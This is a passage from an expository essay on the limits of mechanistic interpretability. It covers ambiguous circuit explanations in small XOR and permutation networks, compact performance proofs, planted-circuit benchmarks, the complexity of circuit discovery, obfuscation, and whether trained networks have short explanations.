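where $p_i$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $i$. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four has an entropy of 2. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, and some features with high entropy still had accurate descriptions. In the randomised models, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. So training did make a difference, but the average description score hid it.

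The score is still useful in some cases. In Anthropic's 2023 study, it separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues found a wider gap in their smaller models than in their larger ones. But a high score is evidence of something learned only if a randomised copy of the same model scores clearly lower. Tigges and colleagues' tests of neuron descriptions need the same comparison.

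### Many explanations for one small network

A randomised network can expose an explanation that would fit anything. It doesn't help when several explanations fit the trained network and contradict each other. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence, judged by a fixed standard, singles it out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It computed "exclusive or", the operation that the 6502's adder uses. There are several ways to do this, including these two:

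| A | B | Method 1: A or B | Method 1: A and B | Method 2: A without B | Method 2: B without A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Method 1 outputs 1 if "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false. Method 2 outputs 1 if either of its intermediate results is 1. The two methods give identical outputs, but an investigator who can read the neurons might expect to find out which intermediate results the network computes.

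Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies. They first looked for circuits by removing every possible combination of neurons and connections and checking whether the remainder still worked, and found 85 that computed the right answer perfectly on their own. They then tried to label every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

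Much of the ambiguity comes from turning activations into 0s and 1s. A neuron that adds two binary inputs, A and B, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes "A or B" if activations above 0.5 count as 1, and "A and B" if the threshold is 1.5. Later neurons rule out some of these thresholds, but not all.

The other strategy starts with a proposed method and searches for neurons that carry its intermediate results. The investigator tests each match with activation patching, checking whether the output changes as the method predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two methods of computing exclusive or and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each method. So two incompatible explanations can both pass all of these tests.

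Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the two layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the other strategy. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. Training the network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

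That last result gives some hope for language models, which perform many tasks. Exclusive or is also an unusually weak test, because each label has to fit only four possible inputs. And a circuit that works by itself may be a backup that the intact network hardly relies on, so the 85 circuits may not explain normal operation equally well. But the same problem appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, where Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

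Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict the network's answers can use any explanation that predicts them, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that give identical predictions. The choice of explanation matters more to an engineer who wants to repair the network, because two explanations that locate the same step in different neurons lead to different repairs.

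### Two accounts of networks that combine shuffles

Researchers have disagreed in this way about a real result. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine two shuffles, or permutations, of five objects into a single shuffle. There are 120 possible shuffles, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to combine. The order matters because doing $a$ and then $b$ usually gives a different result from doing $b$ and then $a$.

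Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network represents each shuffle $a$ by a table of numbers, the matrix $\rho(a)$. The matrices are such that multiplying two of them gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The network would do this multiplication and then score every possible answer $c$ with the formula

$$\text{score}(c) = \mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. It is largest when $c$ is the right answer. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the formula becomes $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is the clock method apart from the factor of 2. The matrix account therefore extended an explanation that had already succeeded.

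The evidence looked strong. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and keeping only that part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices of the combined shuffles from the neurons' activity. When they removed the part of the activity corresponding to the main set, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, well above the roughly 4.8 expected from guessing.

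Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same design on the same task and came to a different explanation. In their account, a group of neurons checks whether the combined shuffle moves an object from, say, place 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves the object in place 1 to some middle place $k$. The second shuffle moves whatever is in some middle place $m$ to place 5. The object ends up in place 5 only if $k$ and $m$ are the same. The network gives each middle place a number $p$, such as −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and a neuron computes

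$$\max(0,\; p_m - p_k)$$

The neuron's activation is zero if the places match. If $p_m$ is 2 and $p_k$ is −2, its activation is 4. Swapping these values makes its activation zero, but a partner neuron with the signs reversed then has an activation of 4. When either neuron is active, the network raises the scores of answers that don't move place 1 to place 5, relative to those that do. With five starting places and five final places, 25 such checks are enough to identify any shuffle. The shuffles that share a middle place form a coset, so this is called the coset account.

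Over 99% of the neurons that Stander and colleagues examined followed this pattern to at least some degree. Removing the rest left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. The interventions also gave the expected results. Reversing the signs of both $p_m$ and $p_k$ did no harm, while reversing only one reduced the accuracy to 0%. Replacing $\max(0, x)$ with the absolute value of $x$ lowered the loss, as expected if one neuron could then replace two partners. Stander and colleagues argued that the matrix account doesn't predict this.

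Stander and colleagues also pointed out that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account equally well. For the main set of matrices, the trace equals the number of objects that $c$ and the right answer put in the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer that differs by one swap scores 2. A network that counted matching places would therefore produce the scores that Chughtai and colleagues had predicted, without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues looked for the multiplication and found evidence of it only in a simple part of the network that tracks whether a shuffle consists of an odd or even number of swaps.

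### From presence to role

The principles Hu and colleagues propose help locate the disagreement. As with probes on language models, finding information in a system's activity doesn't show that the system uses it. For example, researchers can use activity in much of the visual system to tell what category of object a person is looking at, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise the object. To show that a system uses the information, an investigator has to change that information and find that later steps or behaviour change accordingly.

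Even then, the investigator may not know what role the information plays. Hu and colleagues recommend stating exactly what operation a part is supposed to perform, then predicting which quantities a disturbance should change, where and when, and which it should leave unchanged. After working out the roles, the investigator still has to show how they depend on each other, and can then check which parts of the account hold for other networks.

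Chughtai and colleagues showed that the matrices were present in the shuffling networks by recovering them. They then removed this part of the activity and showed that it mattered. Neither result showed that the neurons multiplied matrices. Stander and colleagues tested a more specific role for individual neurons, but did not explain exactly how the neurons' contributions add up to the right answer.

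Hu and colleagues also warn that every step depends on the choice of measurement. For instance, separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different individual features even when those features together cover the same part of the activity. Someone who trained only one autoencoder would not discover this.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Someone who knows why a network gives the right answers should be able to prove that it does, with less work than trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that relied on this explanation to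 different degrees:

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | About 140 trillion |
| Check attention and copying separately | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee falls because the explanation is only approximately true, and a proof has to allow for the largest error the unexplained part could cause. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to test any account of a network's mechanism, because they measure both how accurate and how simple the account is.

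In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied this test to the dispute about shuffles and proposed a third account. They found that the numbers the network gives to the middle places are the positions of five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, measured along a single line. The matrices move these points around, so the matrix and coset accounts had each described part of the same structure.

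In the new account, all 25 checks also use the same line, so a score depends only on how an answer differs from the right one. One question is therefore enough to check an ideal version of the network on all 14,400. The account also solves an earlier puzzle about why networks tended to use one set of four-by-four matrices rather than another of the same size. The first set needs 5 points and therefore 25 neurons, while the second needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

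To get a guarantee for a real network, Wu and colleagues built the ideal version from its weights and calculated how far the right answer's score led the others. They then calculated the most the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is larger than the possible error, the real network must be right.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every question. They guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that many of these networks really were different. In some, the neurons did not all use the same line, and in others, some of the 25 checks were missing. These networks still fitted the earlier observations about matrices and cosets, so only the attempt at a proof had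 exposed these differences.

A proof based on the coset account guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, because they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning the informal explanation into a proof. A more damaging result came when they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and the results went in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the account, but the original results supported it only weakly.

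Proofs of this kind become harder as networks grow, because small errors add up. Suppose ten parts of a network can each shift a score by up to 0.2, and the right answer leads by 1. If the errors are unrelated, they will typically add up to about 0.6 or less, which leaves the right answer ahead. But a proof has to allow for all ten errors pointing the same way and adding up to 2, so it can't guarantee the right answer. A proof also needs an exact definition of a right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for most of what a language model writes.

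### Networks with planted answers

Researchers can also test a method on a network whose workings they chose. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns readable code into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then run an interpretability method on the weights and compare the result with the code. *InterpBench* (2024) offers 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits, so their weights are more realistic than compiled ones.

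The InterpBench networks make it possible to rank methods. One tool, ACDC, tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter. It identified the true circuits much better than subnetwork probing did, but not detectably better than a method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients.

The main objection to planted answers is that they may differ from learned ones. A programmer can plant only a procedure that somebody has thought of, and a trained network may use a different one. Stander and colleagues were surprised by the circuits they found, even in a tiny network with a well-understood task. Each InterpBench network also has a single circuit, while a language model uses the same parts for many tasks. *Tracr* acknowledges that some limits on the realism of compiled models are fundamental.

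*InterpBench* argues that a method that can't find the circuits planted in its networks won't give faithful results in leading language models. This is reasonable for tools that search for circuits, but less convincing for sparse autoencoders, which need many rarely active features that a network with one small task may not have. Finding a planted circuit is also weak evidence that a method can find circuits learned in training.

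Lindsay would therefore test the tools of neuroscience on ordinary trained networks, whose workings nobody knows in advance. Researchers would try many tools on many networks and record one of four outcomes for each pairing: no interpretable result, an insight too vague to act on, an insight precise enough to suggest an experiment, or an insight that the experiment confirmed. For example, a network might recognise handwritten digits in pictures with several kinds of visual noise. If a tool separates the network's activity into patterns for the digit and patterns for the noise, removing the noise patterns should improve recognition.

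Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the tools and networks beforehand, perhaps in a public registration, and to report every result. Otherwise they may try a tool on ten networks and publish only the two successes, and readers won't know about the eight failures.

The proposal's weak point is that the coset account would have earned the top grade. A confirmed prediction is much stronger evidence if a rival explanation predicts a different result, so researchers would have to look for rivals before choosing the experiment. They also couldn't measure how much a tool had missed, as they easily can on a network with a planted circuit.

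The two kinds of test also differ in what a failure means. If a tool finds nothing in a compiled network, the tool is at fault, because the code the network was compiled from is a short, correct description that the tool could have found. If every tool fails on an ordinary trained network, there may be no such description to find. Lindsay thinks neuroscientists should take such a result seriously, since it would raise the same doubt about brains.

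## Systems that may have no short explanation

Lillicrap and Kording give the main reason to expect that some trained networks have no short description. The file that stores a network is already a complete description of it, but nobody can follow a list of millions of weights. They doubt that anyone can shorten the list much and still have a working network. Most of the information in the weights comes from the world, and much of the world follows no rule. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No principle connects these facts, and people have similar knowledge about roughly 30,000 kinds of object.

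### Rules and directories

A table of the products of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. Anyone who loses the table can rebuild it from the rules of long multiplication, which fit on a page. A telephone directory with a million entries is different. If the telephone company assigned seven-digit numbers at random, knowing one subscriber's number doesn't help anyone work out the next. Each number takes

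$$\log_2 10^7 \approx 23.3 \text{ bits}$$

so the numbers alone need about 23 million bits, or nearly 3 megabytes, however cleverly somebody encodes them.

Most sequences of bits are like the directory, because there aren't enough short descriptions to go round. For sequences of $n$ bits, the share with a description at least ten bits shorter is at most

$$\frac{2^{n-9} - 1}{2^n} < \frac{1}{512}$$

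A language model's knowledge of capital cities is like the directory, and the addition network's circular method is like long multiplication.

Lillicrap and Kording's other main example, the game of Go, doesn't quite fit either description. They point out that any small set of rules for playing Go well leaves a great deal still to learn. But the rules of the game are short, and so is a program that plays perfectly by trying every possible continuation. That program would never finish, because even if a game had only 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices each, there would be $10^{1600}$ games to check. Perfect play in Go therefore has a short description that takes too much time to use, unlike facts about balloons, which take up too much space.

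Lindsay replies that researchers should at least be able to describe a network more briefly than by listing all its weights and activations, although the description may not be satisfying. This is almost certainly right, but the shorter description may still be too long to understand. According to Lillicrap and Kording, researchers could not readily compress networks that classify photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. That is far fewer than the roughly 60 million weights in AlexNet, an early network of this kind, but still too many for people to make sense of.

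Lillicrap and Kording disagree with Lindsay about what a short description has to do. They want a model that one person could explain to another and that could then recognise objects or play Go. Lindsay accepts explanations that leave out most of the detail. For example, one account of the visual cortex says that each area separates the activity patterns for different objects a little more than the area before it. This account is too general to be used to recognise objects, but it suggests experiments. Lillicrap and Kording also accept that a simplified model might help to predict eye movements. Their argument gives strong reason to doubt that a short description could do what a network does, but much weaker reason to doubt that short statements about the network can be true.

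They recommend studying what shapes learning in networks and brains, rather than the result of that learning. In a network, this is the architecture, the learning rule and the training objective, which together fit into a few pages of code. In a brain, it is the anatomy and the rules by which connections change. They estimate that human DNA contains at most 6 billion bits, much of it redundant, which limits how complicated the inherited part can be. They suggest that people who map connectomes look for large-scale anatomy and repeated patterns, which genes probably specify, and focus less on which exact neurons connect.

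This is good advice for building the next network, but it is less useful for a question about one particular network, since the same training code can produce different results. Addition networks that start from different random weights can settle on different frequencies, and an investigator can't determine which ones from the code alone.

### Computations without shortcuts

Wolfram (2024), in *What’s Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, argues that the problem lies in the computation itself. His argument comes from cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. One example is rule 146:

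| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the cell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 146. From a random first row, this rule produces patterns that look random. Wolfram thinks many such systems are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no shortcut for predicting them, so finding the millionth row requires working out all the rows before it.

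To connect this with machine learning, Wolfram built grids in which each cell could follow either of two rules. A program changed one cell's rule at a time and kept the change if the result was no worse. In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that died out after exactly 50 steps. The program reached the goal repeatedly, in a different way each time, and most of its solutions had no recognisable mechanism. Wolfram compares them to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around. He concludes that training finds complicated computations that happen to work, and that forcing it to find understandable ones would probably make it much less powerful.

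The experiments support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Wolfram found a simple solution to the 50-step problem that needs the second rule in only one well-chosen place. The search normally missed this solution, but nothing in the search favoured simple ones. In the addition network, weight decay did favour a compact method, and the network became better at its task. Wolfram infers irreducibility mainly from how complicated the solutions look, but the addition network's weights would also have looked complicated before anyone noticed the circles.

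#### What a coarser view can recover

Even a truly irreducible system can have simple properties. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for them in cellular automata by grouping cells into blocks, discarding some of the detail and checking whether the blocks followed a rule of their own. For rule 146, they used blocks of three cells and looked at every third step. They counted a block as 1 if all three cells were 1, and as 0 otherwise. The blocks then exactly follow rule 128, in which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step.

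The table shows why. Three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row, so a long run of 1s never forms from anything except a longer run. Each step removes one cell from each end:

$$L_t = L_0 - 2t$$

where $L_0$ is the starting length and $L_t$ the length after $t$ steps, as long as any of the run remains. A run of 2,003 cells will be three cells long after 1,000 steps, whatever the rest of the row looks like. Nobody has to calculate the steps in between.

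Israeli and Goldenfeld had a proof of irreducibility for rule 110, which can imitate any computer program, but not for rule 146. However, the simple description they found for rule 110 is trivial, amounting to the fact that the sequence 01010 never appears after the first row. They also describe a more useful, purpose-built system in which every cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, so anyone who ignores the letters can easily predict the digits.

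Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser descriptions for 240 of the 256 simplest rules. The other 16 included rule 30, which people have used to generate random numbers. They didn't know whether those 16 have no such description or their computers were too slow to find one.

Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems contain "pockets" of simpler behaviour, and asks whether people will care about those pockets. The formula for rule 146, for example, describes only long runs, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know about a single cell. Wolfram's question is the right one for neural networks, because anyone with the weights can already predict a network's answer by running it.

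### How hard is it to find a circuit?

A network may also have a short explanation that is too hard to find. A network with 300 neurons contains about $2 \times 10^{90}$ different sets of neurons, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can test them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked which searches have a faster method. They studied networks of ordinary neurons in layers, without attention:

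| What the investigator wants to find | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A small set of neurons that gives the network's answer by itself | Intractable | Intractable, and harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer | Intractable | Intractable |
| A small set that includes a neuron from every working circuit | Intractable | Intractable |
| A working circuit of any size, with one neuron that it certainly needs | Tractable | Not settled |
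| Neurons that are active for one list of inputs and inactive for another | Tractable | Not settled |

"Intractable" here means that no known method is guaranteed to finish in time that grows as a power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For the first two searches on a given input, a proposed answer can still be checked quickly. If a circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking is hard. The problem remains hard for shallower networks and under the kinds of guaranteed approximation that Adolfi and colleagues studied. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, uses such results to argue against the belief that complete access to a network is a shortcut to understanding it.

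The last search in the table is easy because an investigator can examine the neurons one at a time, as with tuning curves. Finding a circuit with one essential neuron is also quick. Suppose the investigator lists 1,000 neurons to remove in order. The network works with none removed and fails with all of them removed, so there must be a point in the list where removing one more neuron breaks it. The investigator tries removing the first 500. If the network still works, there is a breaking point later in the list. If it fails, there is one among the first 500. Halving the range about ten times identifies a neuron whose removal breaks the circuit left after removing all the neurons before it. But that circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons it doesn't need.

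An example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how much this matters. A network has two inputs, $A$ and $B$, and six parts, which it combines with "exclusive or":

$$B \oplus A \oplus A \oplus (A \oplus B) \oplus (A \oplus B) \oplus 0 = B$$

Any value combined with itself gives 0, so the pairs cancel and the output is always $B$. The circuit that an investigator finds depends on how strictly "minimal" is defined:

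| Standard | Circuit that meets it |
|---|---|
| Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Removing any combination of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| No smaller circuit works | Part 1 |

Someone who found parts 2 and 4 would conclude that the network mixes $A$ into $B$ and then removes $A$, while someone who found part 1 would conclude that it copies $B$. Lesioning one part at a time can't reduce the circuit made of parts 1, 2 and 3, because parts 2 and 3 can be removed only together. Hadad and colleagues have methods that guarantee circuits of the weaker kinds, and they tested them on standard image networks. The number of tests their method for the second standard needs may grow with the square of the number of parts, up to about a million for 1,000 parts.

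#### Worst cases and trained networks

A proof of intractability concerns the hardest possible networks, which training may rarely produce. Checking whether two logic circuits always give the same output is also intractable in the worst case, yet chip analysts use solvers to do this for adders. Adolfi and colleagues point out that some of the hard searches they studied can be translated into a form these solvers handle. They analysed worst cases because researchers know too little about trained networks to assume anything more favourable.

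They also say the evidence so far suggests that trained networks lack a helpful structure, since existing methods often find circuits that are larger than necessary or fail on new inputs. But a poor choice of units would cause the same failures. The proofs also concern small circuits with exact properties, while many investigators would be satisfied with a somewhat larger circuit that works most of the time. Vilas and colleagues suggest getting around the problem another way, by choosing units larger than neurons, partly because people can find explanations in terms of such units more efficiently.

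Faster, approximate methods exist for language models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that infers the connections statistically, using computation that grows only as a power of the model's size. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because the method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. It is less clear how much to trust such results. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study in which the circuits found by a popular method changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts.

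### Programs written to be unreadable

Someone with complete access to a system may still be unable to work out how it works, even if a person designed every part of it. Programmers have long scrambled their code to stop others from copying or altering it. Most of their methods were weak, and attackers broke all 97 entries in a 2021 contest for such methods. Cryptographers have since found a way to scramble code with a mathematical guarantee.

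The strongest guarantee would be that the scrambled program reveals nothing except its outputs. *Obfuscation* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) explains that a 2001 result ruled this out as a general method, because someone who has a program's code can do things that someone who can only query it cannot, such as running the program on its own code.

Cryptographers therefore settled for indistinguishability obfuscation. Take two programs, $P_0$ and $P_1$, that have the same length and always give the same outputs. An obfuscator $O$ scrambles one of them, using some random choices. The guarantee is that for every test $D$ that runs in a reasonable time,

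$$\Big|\Pr[D(O(P_0)) = 1] - \Pr[D(O(P_1)) = 1]\Big|$$

is negligibly small. In other words, nobody who examines the scrambled program can do noticeably better than guess which of the two it came from. For example, the two programs might compute "exclusive or" by different methods. After obfuscation, a reader could still run the program and see what it computes, but couldn't tell which method the programmer had used.

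This guarantee means that if some equivalent program of the same length hides a secret, scrambling the original program hides it too. Scrambling the equivalent program can't reveal the secret, because anyone who had that program could have scrambled it themselves, and nobody can tell its scrambled version from the scrambled version of the original.

*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* shows how to build such an obfuscator if four mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) note that a quantum computer could solve one of them. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write that it is still an open question whether any version can resist quantum computers, and many of the assumptions behind the leading candidates have turned out to be false. Beliefs about which problems are hard can also change quickly. Anthropic recently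 announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles designed to withstand quantum computers (Ben-Sasson, 2026, *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*).

Nobody can use these obfuscators yet. The mainstream versions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. Buterin's post *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) describes a much faster design, but it is still impractical and relies on less tested assumptions.

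Obfuscation is therefore a counterexample in principle to the idea that designed systems are understandable. It gives little reason to think that trained networks are unreadable in the same way, because it requires elaborate machinery and ordinary training contains nothing similar. It does reveal a weakness in Lillicrap and Kording's advice, though, because understanding how a system was made may not explain how it works. Anyone can read the obfuscator's code and understand each step, but this doesn't help them read the programs it produces.

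### The case for a theory of deep learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent argument for optimism. It argues that a mathematical theory of training is already emerging. Researchers know the architecture, the data, the objective and the rule that changes the weights, but these interact in complicated ways. Simon and colleagues expect to handle this complexity as physicists do, by predicting a few overall quantities instead of following every weight.

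Some of these predictions already work. A model's error tends to fall as a power of its size $N$:

$$\text{error} \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

leaving out the error that no model could avoid. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, a model ten times as large would make about 21% less error. Theory has also helped engineers choose the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. The best rate normally falls as networks get wider, so a rate that suits a small model can be wrong for a large one. If engineers scale the starting weights and training steps in the way the theory prescribes, the best rate stays nearly constant, and they can find it cheaply on a small model.

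Different networks can also be surprisingly similar. Image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into almost identical pictures. There is evidence that the internal activity of different models becomes more alike as they improve, although this finding depends on how researchers measure similarity. If the finding holds up, researchers would not need a new theory for every network.

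Lillicrap and Kording had already questioned the comparison with physics. A few numbers such as temperature and pressure can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may be unique, and may carry effects of events as far back as the animal's birth. This is a good objection to a short theory of what a brain or network has learned. It is weaker against a theory of how fast a network learns, and the successful predictions are mostly about learning speed.

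Simon and colleagues expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, and leave those to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. They also acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate $\alpha$ from first principles in realistic settings, or define a feature precisely. Even Wolfram, who expects no general mathematical science of machine learning, notes that large systems have smooth and regular training curves. So a theory of training could succeed completely and still not explain why a model gave a particular answer.

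The theory could, however, help settle whether short explanations exist. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether training favours simple functions, and in what sense of "simple". If it does, trained networks may be very different from the worst cases in the complexity proofs. But a simple function can have a very complicated mechanism, as in an obfuscated adder, so the theory would also have to show that training favours simple mechanisms.

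### What would count as evidence?

Finding a short explanation shows that one exists, but no general procedure can show that there isn't one. Suppose a program could calculate the length of the shortest description of any sequence. A second program could use it to find and print the first sequence whose shortest description is over a million bits long. But the second program would itself be a description of that sequence, and it could be far shorter than a million bits. This contradiction means the first program can't exist.

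Repeated failure isn't proof either. Jonas and Kording's analyses failed on a chip whose explanation is in textbooks.

Researchers can be more certain that a network has no short explanation when they know how much arbitrary information it has learned. If they train a network on a phone directory of a million random seven-digit numbers and it recalls them all correctly, no complete account of its answers can be much shorter than 23 million bits. The way it looks up a name could still have a short explanation.

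For an ordinary network, researchers could practically test for a short explanation by measuring how accuracy improves as explanations get longer. They could write accounts of one page, ten pages and 100 pages about the same behaviour, then use each to predict the network's answers to new inputs and the effects of new lesions. For a behaviour like playing tic-tac-toe, accuracy would be nearly perfect after a few rules. If accuracy instead rose slowly with every added page, whichever units the researchers chose, that would be good evidence that the behaviour has no useful short explanation. The evidence would not apply to other behaviour in the same network.

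The test would need a control, because an obfuscated program could produce the same slow rise even if its author had started from ten readable lines. The control could be networks of similar size with planted procedures. A slow rise would be evidence that the trained network has no short explanation only if the researchers' short accounts of the planted procedures succeeded.
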